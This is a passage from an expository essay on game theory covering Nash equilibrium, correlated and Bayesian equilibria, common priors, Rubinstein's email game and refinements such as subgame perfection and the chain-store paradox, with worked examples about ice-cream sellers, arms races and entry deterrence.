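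Lucas (1968), in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*, constructed a ten-player game that has no stable set. Some people had hoped to use the *core* instead, which is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on, but the core of the dollar game is empty because some pair of players can improve on any division. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* describes games with 14 or more players that have an empty core and no stable set. Forgó reports that every four-player game has a stable set and that the question was still open in 2004 for games with five to nine players. Games without a stable set may be rare, since small changes to the known examples restore one. But von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted principles of rational behaviour for every situation, and stable sets cannot provide them.

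### Nash equilibrium

In 1950 John Nash, a 21-year-old doctoral student at Princeton, published a one-page paper that set coalitions aside and dealt with noncooperative games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If *uᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff, the strategies *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are an equilibrium when, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *t*,

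*uᵢ*(*s*₁, …, *sᵢ*, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *uᵢ*(*s*₁, …, *t*, …, *s*ₙ).

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. His proof has four steps:

1. Treat each list of mixed strategies, one per player, as a point in space. These points form a solid region without holes or dents.
2. Match each point with all its best replies, meaning the lists in which every player does as well as possible against the others' strategies at the original point.
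3. Check two properties of this matching. Payoffs change smoothly as the probabilities change, so best replies never disappear suddenly. And if two strategies are tied as a player's best reply, every random mixture of them is tied too, so the set of best replies has no gaps.
4. Apply a theorem that the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani had published in 1941. Any matching with these properties has a *fixed point*, here a list of strategies that is among its own best replies. Such a list is an equilibrium.

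The sellers' game illustrates a fixed point. If your rival goes to the station with a probability below 0.8, your best reply is the station, and above 0.8 it is the beach. At 0.8, either location earns you $72 on average, so any mixture of the two is a best reply. The game has three equilibria: you at the station and your rival at the beach, the reverse, and each of you going to the station with probability 0.8. Choosing among several equilibria is a large, separate problem.

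The third step of the proof relies on expected utility. Under the independence axiom, someone who is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either option and any lottery over the two. If Moriarty found a random choice worse than either station, his set of best replies would have a gap between the two stations, and his game with Holmes would have no equilibrium. A preference for randomizing, like that of the mother in Machina's example who has one treat for two children, would not cause this problem.

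In a two-person zero-sum game, Nash's equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies, so von Neumann's theorem is a special case of Nash's. In other games, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees protection to a player who is wrong about her opponent. A seller who goes to the station because she expects her rival to be at the beach earns $60 if she is wrong, less than the $72 she could have guaranteed.

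As Giocoli explains, Nash proposed treating negotiations as moves in a larger noncooperative game, so that a theory of independent players could also cover agreements.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known example of an equilibrium is one that both players regret. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker, who supervised Nash's thesis, added the story. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or confess. Higher payoffs are better:

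| | Second suspect stays silent | Second suspect confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First suspect stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First suspect confesses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other suspect stays silent, confessing gives 5 instead of 3. If the other confesses, confessing gives 1 instead of 0. So each suspect should confess, without needing to predict what the other will do. The only equilibrium is for both to confess and get 1, although each would get 3 if both stayed silent.

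The payoffs already include any concern the suspects have for each other, so loyal friends who prefer silence to a payoff of 5 are playing a different game. Some argue that two equally rational people will reason alike, so each should stay silent, knowing the other will too. Most game theorists reply that the suspects are in separate rooms and neither choice affects the other, so each does better by confessing, whatever the other has decided. Rational people can therefore do worse as a pair than people who keep promises without asking whether they benefit, and both suspects would gain from a binding agreement to stay silent.

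### Why would anyone play an equilibrium?

The prisoners need no theory about each other, but the ice-cream sellers do. In his thesis, Nash gave two reasons to expect equilibrium play, but he left that section out of his 1951 article. Giocoli thinks this omission contributed to economists' long neglect of the idea.

Nash's "mass-action" interpretation concerns large populations whose members meet at random and play the same game many times. They don't need to understand the game. They only learn from experience how much each strategy earns on average, and use those that earn the most. If the share of people using each strategy has stopped changing, these shares form an equilibrium. For example, if 80% of the ice-cream sellers in a large country go to the station, sellers at the station and the beach both earn $72 on average, and no one has a reason to move. No individual seller randomizes,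 but Osborne (2004) explains in *An introduction to game theory* that a population in which a fraction *p* takes some action is equivalent to one in which every member takes it with probability *p*.

Nash expected real populations to reach equilibrium only approximately, because information spreads imperfectly and habits shift. His argument also assumes that the share of players using each strategy has settled, which may never happen. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley described a game in which players who always respond to their opponents' average past play cycle forever.

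Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational play would look like in games that people play only once. He thought the prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to work it out, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to depart from it. Any such prediction must be an equilibrium. But a game with several equilibria has a unique answer in Nash's sense only if players who follow different equilibria still end up in equilibrium. The sellers don't, because if each follows the equilibrium in which she gets the station, they both end up there.

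Two sellers can make this mistake even if each is rational and knows that the other is too. If each expects the other to go to the beach, both respond correctly to a false belief. So equilibrium requires players to have correct expectations as well as be rational.

In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out how much players must know for their expectations about each other to form an equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. If you think I might go to the beach, and you know that I am rational and know what I expect of you, then the beach must be a best reply to my expectations. The same is true of everything else you think I might do, and of everything I think you might do, so our expectations form an equilibrium.

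For three or more players, as Giocoli summarizes their result, the expectations must be *common knowledge*: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The players also need a *common prior*, a single probability distribution that they all held before receiving different information. Without these conditions, Ann and Bob might expect different things of Carol, and no single strategy would fit both expectations.

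Aumann and Brandenburger's approach also removes a puzzle about mixed strategies. When Holmes uses his best probabilities, Moriarty's expected payoff is 40 at either station, so he has no reason to randomize. In their approach, Moriarty's mixed strategy describes what Holmes expects him to do, so Moriarty need not randomize and may already know where he will get off, as long as Holmes does not know.

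But these are strong requirements. People rarely know exactly what their rivals expect, and it is hard to see how they would find out before playing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would also have disliked this approach, since they refused to treat an intelligent opponent's choice as a chance event with a probability. Giocoli complains that game theorists use equilibrium to avoid explaining how people form correct expectations.

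### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann had already proposed a broader idea in 1974. Suppose the ice-cream sellers toss a coin every morning, and heads means the first seller gets the station. If each expects the other to follow the coin, each does best to follow it too. They average $100 each, compared with $72 if they randomize separately. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a random device picks a strategy for every player, each player learns only their own, and nobody can gain by deviating if the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the device picks each player's strategy independently.

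Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, derive the same idea from the principle that rational people should not be *money pumps*, people who accept bets that together leave them worse off. They imagine an outside observer who can bet with all the players. Anyone who chooses one strategy over another shows that they would accept a bet that pays the chosen strategy's payoff minus the other's. For example, a prisoner who stays silent rather than confessing accepts a bet that loses 2 if the other prisoner stays silent and 1 if the other confesses, so the observer is certain to win.

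An outcome is *jointly coherent* if no combination of such bets lets the observer take money from the group in that outcome without risking a loss in another. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Players who avoid exploitation as a group therefore behave as if they shared a common prior, which Aumann had to assume. The proof does not require completeness either, so the players need not compare every pair of gambles.

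The result depends on using money bets as a proxy for utility. The test is also sometimes very weak. All four outcomes of the sellers' game pass it, including the one in which both sit on the beach and earn $40. It is also less clear why a player should care about the group's losses than about her own.

### Finding an equilibrium

Players who want to play an equilibrium still have to find one. In a two-person zero-sum game this is fairly easy. The first player looks for the probabilities that give the largest number *v* such that their average payoff is at least *v* against each of the opponent's strategies. This is a *linear program*, a standard problem that computers can solve quickly even when the payoff table has thousands of rows. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are also linear inequalities, so one is similarly easy to find from a payoff table.

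Nash equilibria in general are much harder to find. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no quick way to find it. In 2006 the computer scientists Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. These problems are like following a path through an enormous maze from a known entrance. The path must end somewhere, but nobody knows a method that is always much faster than walking it. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed that the problem is this hard even with only two players.

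If no computer can find the equilibrium of a large game in a reasonable time, the people in a market probably can't either, which is a problem for using equilibrium to predict what they will do. However, the proof that equilibria are hard to compute concerns the worst cases, and many games that economists study have a structure that makes them easy to solve.

Zero-sum games can also be too large to solve by writing out a table. In chess, White has 20 first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so Black has 20²⁰ plans for the first reply alone, about 1 followed by 26 zeros. Poker programs avoid listing complete plans. In *counterfactual regret minimization*, a program plays against itself and records its regret for each alternative at each decision, meaning how much more it would have won with that alternative. It then chooses the alternatives with high regret more often. In two-person zero-sum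 games, the average of its strategies over time approaches an equilibrium.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used a version of this method to almost perfectly solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even an ideal opponent would win on average only about a thousandth of the big blind, a compulsory opening bet, per hand against it. Two years later Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker without fixed bet sizes. Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. With six players, regret minimization is no longer guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, and Brown and Sandholm doubted that an equilibrium was the right target. If every player picks a different equilibrium and follows their own part of it, the combination may not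 be an equilibrium.

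## How can a game be analysed when players do not know each other's aims?

In the games described so far, the players knew each other's payoffs. Holmes knew what Moriarty wanted, and each ice-cream seller knew the takings at the beach. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said they could not avoid assuming that everyone is completely informed about the physical characteristics of the situation (quoted in Morris, 2018, *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*). But firms rarely know their rivals' costs, and governments rarely know each other's intentions.

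Suppose two countries must each decide in secret whether to arm or disarm. A peaceful country has these payoffs:

| | Rival arms | Rival disarms |
|---|---|---|
| It arms | 0 | 0 |
| It disarms | −4 | 2 |

If the rival disarms with probability *q*, a peaceful country's expected payoff from disarming is 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 4. It should therefore disarm only if *q* is at least two thirds. An aggressive country prefers to arm whatever its rival does.

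### The regress of beliefs

If you lead a peaceful country and your spies have convinced you that the rival is peaceful too, you still can't tell whether to disarm. The rival's leaders will arm if they think there is an even chance that you are aggressive, and then you should arm as well. So you need a belief about what they believe about you. Even if they are sure that you are peaceful, they may worry that you will arm out of fear because you doubt their intentions. You therefore also need a belief about what they believe about your beliefs, and so on without end.

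In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) called these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations, and thought this regress was the main reason for the lack of progress on such games. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. In a game with five players, each player has 4 first-order expectations about the others' payoffs and 16 second-order ones.

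R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa tried to solve the problem in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions* by letting players hold beliefs about the game instead of knowing it. Giocoli (2008), in *Three alternative (?) stories on the late 20th-century rise of game theory*, judges that their complicated technique was unsuccessful. According to the 1994 Nobel *Award ceremony speech*, game theorists came to regard the difficulty as insurmountable. Harsanyi shared that year's economics prize with Nash and Reinhard Selten.

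### Harsanyi's lottery

The economist John Harsanyi treated a player's aims like a hand of cards. A poker player can't see her opponent's hand, but she knows the deck and how likely each hand is. Poker is a game of *imperfect* information, because the players know the rules but not everything that has happened. When players don't know each other's aims, the game has *incomplete* information, because the rules include everyone's payoffs. Harsanyi showed how to turn a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information.

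Harsanyi gave each player a *type*, which is everything that player privately knows, including their own payoffs and their beliefs about the others. Before the game starts, an imaginary lottery draws a type for every player. All the players know the lottery's probabilities, called the common prior, but each sees only their own type. Each then works out how likely the others' types are, just as a poker player estimates her opponents' hands after looking at her own cards.

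Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, illustrates this with two gamblers who can bet on whether a die in another room will land High (4, 5 or 6) or Low (1, 2 or 3). The first gambler learns whether the number is odd or even, and the second learns whether it is prime (2, 3 or 5). Suppose the die lands on 2. The first gambler knows only that the number is 2, 4 or 6, so she gives High a probability of 2/3. She also gives a probability of 1/3 to the number being prime, in which case the second gambler gives High a probability of 1/3; otherwise, he gives it 2/3. She could then work out what he believes about her beliefs, and so on to any depth. The die and the rules about who learns what determine every layer of belief, so nobody has to list them.

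Players may also be unsure which strategies others can use. Harsanyi reduced this to uncertainty about payoffs by treating an unavailable strategy as one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. His approach also covers cases where a player knows that a rival prefers more money to less, but not how much risk the rival would take to get it.

Harsanyi admitted that the lottery is partly a fiction, since it implies a moment when a player exists but doesn't yet know their own type. Selten suggested treating every type as a separate player. The arms game would then have four players, a peaceful and an aggressive version of each country, and chance would select one version of each to play. Even a country that knows it is peaceful has to consider what its aggressive version would do, because its rival can't tell which version it faces.

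### Bayesian games and their equilibria

A *Bayesian game* consists of:

- a list of players, 1 to *n*;
- a set of actions for each player *i*;
- a set *Tᵢ* of possible types for each player;
- a payoff *uᵢ*(*a*, *t*) for each player, which may depend on everyone's actions *a* and everyone's types *t*;
- for each type *tᵢ*, a probability distribution *pᵢ*(*t*₋ᵢ | *tᵢ*) over the other players' types, written *t*₋ᵢ.

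If there is a common prior *P*, these beliefs are the conditional probabilities *pᵢ*(*t*₋ᵢ | *tᵢ*) = *P*(*tᵢ*, *t*₋ᵢ)/*P*(*tᵢ*).

A strategy *sᵢ* specifies an action for each of player *i*'s types. The strategies form a *Bayesian equilibrium* if no type of any player expects to gain by changing its action. That is, for every player *i*, every type *tᵢ* and every alternative action *b*,

Σ *pᵢ*(*t*₋ᵢ | *tᵢ*) *uᵢ*(*sᵢ*(*tᵢ*), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ); *t*) ≥ Σ *pᵢ*(*t*₋ᵢ | *tᵢ*) *uᵢ*(*b*, *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ); *t*),

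where each sum runs over all combinations of the other players' types. This is Nash's condition applied to each type, so his theorem guarantees an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, whenever the numbers of players, types and actions are finite.

In the arms game, suppose that each country is aggressive with probability *p*, independently of the other. Aggressive countries always arm. If peaceful countries disarm, a peaceful country expects its rival to disarm with probability 1 − *p*, so disarming pays

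2(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 2 − 6*p*.

This is at least 0, the payoff from arming, only if *p* is at most one third. When *p* is higher, no equilibrium involves disarmament, because a peaceful country needs its rival to disarm with a probability of at least two thirds, and that probability can't exceed 1 − *p*. Mutual arming is an equilibrium for every *p*, because disarming pays −4 if the rival is certain to arm, while arming pays 0.

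At *p* = 0.4, there is a 36% chance that both countries are peaceful, but even then they arm because neither can be confident enough that the other is peaceful. A declaration of peaceful intentions would not help if an aggressive country would declare the same. An inspection that lowered *p* to 0.3 would make disarmament possible, but the countries might still arm out of mutual fear.

Between 1966 and 1968, Harsanyi, Selten, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency through Mathematica, a consulting firm that Morgenstern helped to run. Giocoli describes problems of information as a central focus of the project. Aumann and Maschler studied how far a country can use secret knowledge in repeated dealings with a rival without giving that knowledge away. Economists later applied Bayesian games to bidders who don't know how much their rivals value an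 item, and to firms that fight new competitors to build a reputation for toughness.

In 1973 Harsanyi also used types to explain why people might appear to randomize. In one equilibrium of the ice-cream game, each seller goes to the station with probability 0.8, although both places pay her the same on average. Suppose each seller's liking for the sea view varies slightly from day to day, and only she knows it. She can go to the beach on the one morning in five when she likes the view most. She has a definite reason for every choice, but to her rival there is still an 80% chance that she will be at the station.

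### Can a type hold every layer of belief?

Harsanyi replaced the infinite list of expectations with types, but he did not show that every such list could be a type. Mertens and Zamir (1985) supplied the proof in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*.

Your first-order belief is a probability distribution over the basic facts in dispute, such as which countries are aggressive. Your second-order belief is a distribution over combinations of those facts and your rival's first-order beliefs, and higher orders continue in the same way. These beliefs must be consistent, so if your second-order belief implies a 30% chance that your rival is aggressive, your first-order belief must too.

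Mertens and Zamir proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, a list whose layers fit together determines exactly one belief about the facts and the other player's whole infinite list. There is therefore no need to add a separate belief about the rival's list, then a belief about the rival's belief about yours, and so on in a second endless series. Similarly, consistent probabilities for the first coin toss, the first two tosses, the first three and so on determine a probability for every event involving the infinite sequence.

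Each complete list can therefore serve as a type, which specifies a player's beliefs about the facts and the other players' types. The *universal type space* is the collection of all such types. Mertens and Zamir also showed that any game of this kind can be approximated by one with finitely many states.

Morris points out that economists rarely use this freedom. They usually choose a few simple types, which brings back strong assumptions about what everyone knows, and Morris asks whether this is "a little 'bait and switch'". In the arms game, for example, it is common knowledge that each country gives exactly the probability *p* to its rival being aggressive, so neither has to wonder how frightened the other is.

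### Should everyone start from the same prior?

Savage let rational people start from different priors, but with a common prior they disagree only because they have different information. In 1976 Aumann proved that if two people share a prior and it is common knowledge what probability each gives to an event, the two probabilities are equal. This surprising result is now called the *agreement theorem*.

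To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives the event a probability of *a* and Bob gives it *b*. Let *C* be the set of all states of the world consistent with their common knowledge. We can divide *C* into groups of states that Ann cannot tell apart. In each group she gives the event a probability of *a*, so its probability over the whole of *C* must also be *a*. If we divide *C* by Bob's information instead, the same reasoning gives a probability of *b*. But the common prior gives the event only one probability within *C*, so *a* = *b*.

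The two gamblers can disagree because neither knows the other's opinion. When the die shows 2, the first gives High a probability of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/3. If they announce these probabilities, the first learns that the number is prime and the second learns that it is even. Both now know it is 2, so they agree that High is impossible.

They also have no reason to bet against each other. Before they talk, the first gambler would like an even-money bet on High, and the second would like to take the other side. But the second would take that side only if he knew the number was prime. Since the first knows it is even, she can infer from his acceptance that it is 2 and that she would lose, so she should refuse the bet. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 that, more generally, private information alone will not make people trade if they share a prior and have no other reason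 to trade, such as needing cash or insurance.

People disagree in public and trade shares in enormous quantities. This is evidence against the assumption of a common prior, but it is not conclusive. Some shareholders sell because they need the money, and some traders may be irrational or believe that others are.

Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), asks why economists accept that utilities differ from person to person but not that probabilities do, when Savage derived both separately for each person. Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) argues that if a type only represents a player's present beliefs, including beliefs about others' beliefs, then the players never held a prior at an earlier stage, and it is unclear what the common prior assumption means. One reply is that, in a finite model, a common prior exists exactly when no set of side bets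 with payments that sum to zero would give every type of every player an expected gain. This defines the assumption in terms of present beliefs, but we still need a reason to think that people's beliefs satisfy it.

Aumann's reason for assuming a common prior is that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. If a coin toss at birth made you an optimist and your sister a pessimist, and you both accept that the toss had nothing to do with how well things will go, it is hard to see why you should trust your optimism over her pessimism. But people often disagree about where their convictions come from. Myerson argues in *Game Theory and the First World War* that leaders who encourage consistent beliefs within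 their own societies can make beliefs inconsistent between nations at war. This casts doubt on the arms game's assumption that both countries start from the same *p*.

We can drop the common prior and still analyse a game. Selten's version with a separate player for every type doesn't need one, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* challenges the claim that "anything can happen" without it. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, considered finite models in which the players have different priors but agree on which states are possible. He proved that for any such model and any number *N*, another finite model has a common prior and exactly the same first *N* layers of belief. Asking people what they believe about each other's beliefs, to any finite depth, therefore cannot refute the common prior. The assumption still matters for results such as the agreement theorem, because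 common knowledge involves infinitely many layers.

### Sensitivity to remote beliefs

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that layers beyond the first few can completely change what players do. He used a game about electronic mail, which we can adapt to the two countries.

Suppose everyone knows that country B is peaceful, while country A is aggressive with probability 10%. If they can't communicate, one equilibrium is for B to disarm and for A to disarm if it is peaceful. Disarming then gives B an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, compared with 0 from arming.

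Now suppose the two leaders are connected by computer. If A is peaceful, A's computer sends B's computer a message reporting this. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each leader sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. If A is peaceful, the computers send 100 messages in total on average.

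We might expect this to make disarmament easier, but it makes it impossible:

1. If B receives no message, A is aggressive with a probability of about 92%, so B arms.
2. If A is peaceful but receives no confirmation, the network has lost either A's message or B's reply. A's message is slightly more likely, since B could only reply if it arrived. If the network lost A's message, B arms. So B disarms with a probability below one half, which is less than the two thirds A needs, and A arms.
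3. If B receives the first message and nothing more, the network has lost either B's confirmation or A's next message. The confirmation is slightly more likely, and if the network lost it, A arms by step 2. So B arms too.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. Both players still arm even when each knows that the other is peaceful, knows that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of layers. If it were common knowledge that both were peaceful, they could disarm in equilibrium. Rubinstein found the result paradoxical because it is hard to believe that someone whose screen showed 17 messages would still play safe. We may learn more from the argument about the assumption of unlimited reasoning than about how people would behave.

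In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that such fragility is widespread. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives when we repeatedly delete every action that is not a best reply to anything the others might still do. For any type and any of its rationalizable actions, we can leave the type's first thousand layers of belief almost unchanged and alter the later ones so that this action becomes the only rationalizable one. They assume that, for each action, some conceivable payoffs would make it best whatever the others do.

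When both countries are peaceful and know it, arming and disarming are both rationalizable. Whether a country arms could therefore depend on a doubt many levels deep in the countries' beliefs about each other's beliefs, which nobody could measure. This is a problem for anyone who calls one equilibrium more reasonable than another.

The Stanford economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory was best suited for studying the effects of trading rules that everyone really does know, and was deficient when it assumed common knowledge of one person's beliefs about another's preferences. He thought the theory would come closer to reality only by repeatedly weakening its assumptions about common knowledge. Sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid meet his standard well, because bidders who know what the item is worth to them do best to bid exactly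 that, whatever they believe about the others.

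## Does the theory say which outcome will occur?

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two hunters each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt stag or hare. They can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Second hunter hunts stag | Second hunter hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
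| First hunter hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium. Both hunting hare is another, since a hunter who switches alone to stag sees her payoff fall from 3 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability ¾, which makes either animal worth 3 on average. Both hunters like the stag equilibrium best, but a hunter who doubts that her partner will hunt stag should hunt hare.

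Nash's argument from rational prediction only makes sense if the theory selects a single equilibrium in each game, as van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, so the existence of games with multiple equilibria undermines it. Luce and Raiffa concluded in 1957 that the equilibrium notion "does not serve in general as a guide to action" (quoted in Giocoli).

In response, game theorists looked for *refinements*, which are extra conditions that rule out some equilibria as unreasonable, and for ways to choose among the rest.

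### A threat nobody would carry out

An incumbent firm has a town to itself, and a rival is thinking of opening there. If the rival enters, the incumbent can accept it and share the market, or start a price war that costs both of them money. These payoffs are one case of a game in Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*:

| | Rival's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
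| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, incumbent accepts | ½ | 0 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | −½ | −1 |

In one equilibrium, the rival enters and the incumbent accepts. In another, the incumbent plans to fight, so the rival stays out. The second is a Nash equilibrium because the incumbent never has to fight, so the plan doesn't reduce its payoff. But once the rival has entered, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 0 from accepting, so a rival who understands this will enter.

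In 1965 Selten proposed a condition that excludes such threats. A *subgame* is a part of the game tree that starts at a single decision, where everyone knows what has happened so far, and includes everything that can follow. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if its strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and its only equilibrium is to accept. When players move one at a time and see every earlier move, we can find the subgame perfect equilibria by *backward induction*, which means solving the last decisions, replacing each with its result, and working back to the start.

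Subgame perfection can fail to rule out empty threats when some moves are hidden. Suppose the rival can open on either of two streets, with the same payoffs, and the incumbent must respond before it learns which. Fighting is still the worse response. But no subgame starts at the incumbent's decision, because the incumbent doesn't know which street the rival chose. The only subgame is the whole game, so an equilibrium that relies on the empty threat to fight still counts as subgame perfect.

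Selten dealt with this in 1975 by assuming that at every decision there is a small chance that a player slips and does something unintended. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria of games with such slips, as the chance of a slip shrinks to zero. If the rival opens by mistake one time in a thousand, an incumbent that plans to fight loses 1 on those occasions and gains nothing, so it will plan to accept, whichever street the rival is on. Govindan and Wilson, in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, add that this approach rules out weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It keeps both hunting equilibria, since a partner who slips one time in a thousand gives a hunter no reason to switch. The result can also depend on which slips are more likely, so Myerson proposed that players make a mistake much less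 often if it would hurt them more.

Trembling-hand perfection is hard to check in large games. In a second paper of 1982, Kreps and Wilson offered a more convenient condition. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of strategies together with beliefs, and it has three requirements:

- Whenever players have to choose, they assign probabilities to everything that may have happened so far.
- These beliefs fit the strategies. In particular, players revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, wherever the rule applies.
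- From every decision onwards, including decisions that the strategies would never lead to, each player's plan is the best one given those beliefs and the other players' plans.

Accepting is better for the incumbent whatever it believes about the street, so the threat fails here too. Kreps and Wilson report that every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, and that for almost all payoffs the two conditions allow the same courses of play. However, Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after a zero-probability event, so a sequential equilibrium can rest on very strange beliefs about unexpected moves.

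Suppose the incumbent is either ordinary, with the payoffs above, or tough. A tough incumbent prefers a price war to accepting entry, so it gets 0 from fighting and −1 from accepting. The rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the incumbent is tough, which is too low to keep it out. Before the rival decides, the incumbent can hold a ruinous sale, which lowers a tough incumbent's payoff by 1 and an ordinary one's by 3. Keeping the rival out is worth 2 to either type. In one sequential equilibrium, neither type holds a sale, because the rival would learn nothing from it and would enter anyway.

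In-Koo Cho and David Kreps excluded this equilibrium in 1987 with the *intuitive criterion*. Under this criterion, if a player makes an unexpected move, the others should assign zero probability to any type that would lose by making it however they responded, as long as some other type could gain. An ordinary incumbent loses at least 1 from a sale even if it scares the rival away, while a tough one could gain 1. A rival who sees a sale should therefore conclude that the incumbent is tough and stay out, so a tough incumbent would want to hold one. The criterion does not exclude an equilibrium in which only tough incumbents hold sales. If the sale cost an ordinary incumbent 1.5 instead of 3, both types could gain from it and the criterion would exclude nothing.

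### The chain-store paradox

Now let the incumbent be a chain with shops in 20 towns. It faces a different rival in each town, one after another, and every rival has seen what happened before. In the last town there are no later rivals to frighten off, so the chain will accept entry whatever it has done before. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't influence the twentieth rival, and the chain will accept entry in the nineteenth town as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. Common sense suggests instead that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

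Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called the disagreement between this reasoning and plausible behaviour disturbing. He thought explaining how people act would require a theory of limited rationality. Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational but dropped the assumption that the rivals know the chain's payoffs for certain.

Let *p* be the probability that the rivals give to the chain being tough. The last rival expects only a tough chain to fight, so it stays out if *p* is above ½. Take the rival before that, and suppose *p* is below ½. If an ordinary chain always accepted entry at this point, a fight would prove that the chain was tough and scare off the last rival. An ordinary chain would then want to fight, paying 1 to earn 2. If it always fought, a fight would prove nothing, the last rival would enter anyway, and the chain would have wasted its money. So in equilibrium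 an ordinary chain randomizes, fighting just often enough that after a fight the last rival thinks the chances of toughness are exactly even. This requires a total chance of a fight, counting both types, of 2*p*. (The last rival is then indifferent and stays out half the time, which is just enough to make an ordinary chain willing to randomize.)

The second-to-last rival stays out if the chance of a fight is above ½, which now means that *p* is above ¼. The same argument gives ⅛ for the rival before that, and the threshold halves with every additional town. When ten towns remain, it is 1/1024, so a one-in-a-thousand suspicion is enough to keep rivals out. With 20 towns, the first eleven rivals stay away, so there are no price wars in those towns, and an ordinary chain expects to earn 22 in total, compared with 0 if everyone knew its type.

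Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar conclusion in a companion model, in which cutting prices to drive out rivals is a rational way to maximize profits. Milgrom also pointed out that the chain can gain by fighting even if every rival knows that its payoffs are ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Selten's argument holds only if the chain's payoffs are common knowledge.

The reputation result depends on a further restriction on beliefs. Kreps and Wilson describe a case with two towns and a ⅔ chance that the chain is tough. In one sequential equilibrium, both types accept entry in the first town, because the second rival would treat a fight as a sign of weakness and enter. They exclude this equilibrium by requiring that a fight never make the chain seem less tough. The requirement is sensible, but it is an assumption about how people interpret a move that should not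 occur in equilibrium.

### Why the search for one refinement faded

Early contributors to this literature hoped to find a single solution concept for all games. According to Giocoli, they soon gave up that hope, and refinements accumulated, often based on ad hoc criteria.

One difficulty is that reasonable principles conflict. The two ice-cream sellers from earlier each earn $120 if alone at the station and $80 if alone at the beach. Suppose the first seller can take an office job for $100 instead, and the second seller sees whether she takes it. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, the first seller takes the job because she expects the second to claim the station and leave her the beach. But if she turns the job down, she gives up $100, which only the station could make worthwhile. The second seller should therefore infer that she is heading for the station, and go to the beach. The first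 seller would then earn $120, so she should turn the job down.

Game theorists call this inference from past moves *forward induction*. In backward induction, players ignore past moves and consider only what is best from now on. The first seller's refusal of the job reveals a great deal about her plans if it was deliberate, but nothing if it was a mistake, as in Selten's trembling-hand story. The payoffs alone don't determine which explanation is right.

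A related problem is that backward induction assumes players will act rationally even after they have done something the theory rules out. A rival who has watched the chain fight five times must still expect it to behave rationally in the sixth town. Van Damme (2014), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already criticized this assumption.

In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens tried to settle the matter with axioms. They listed properties that a rational solution should have, such as depending only on the payoff table and not on how one draws the game tree. A single equilibrium usually can't have them all, so they considered sets of equilibria. In 1989 Mertens found a definition that satisfies the whole list, but it uses advanced topology. As van Damme remarks, nobody fully understands why the intuitive question of how to exclude empty threats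 should need such sophisticated mathematics. It is also hard to believe that ordinary players reason this way.

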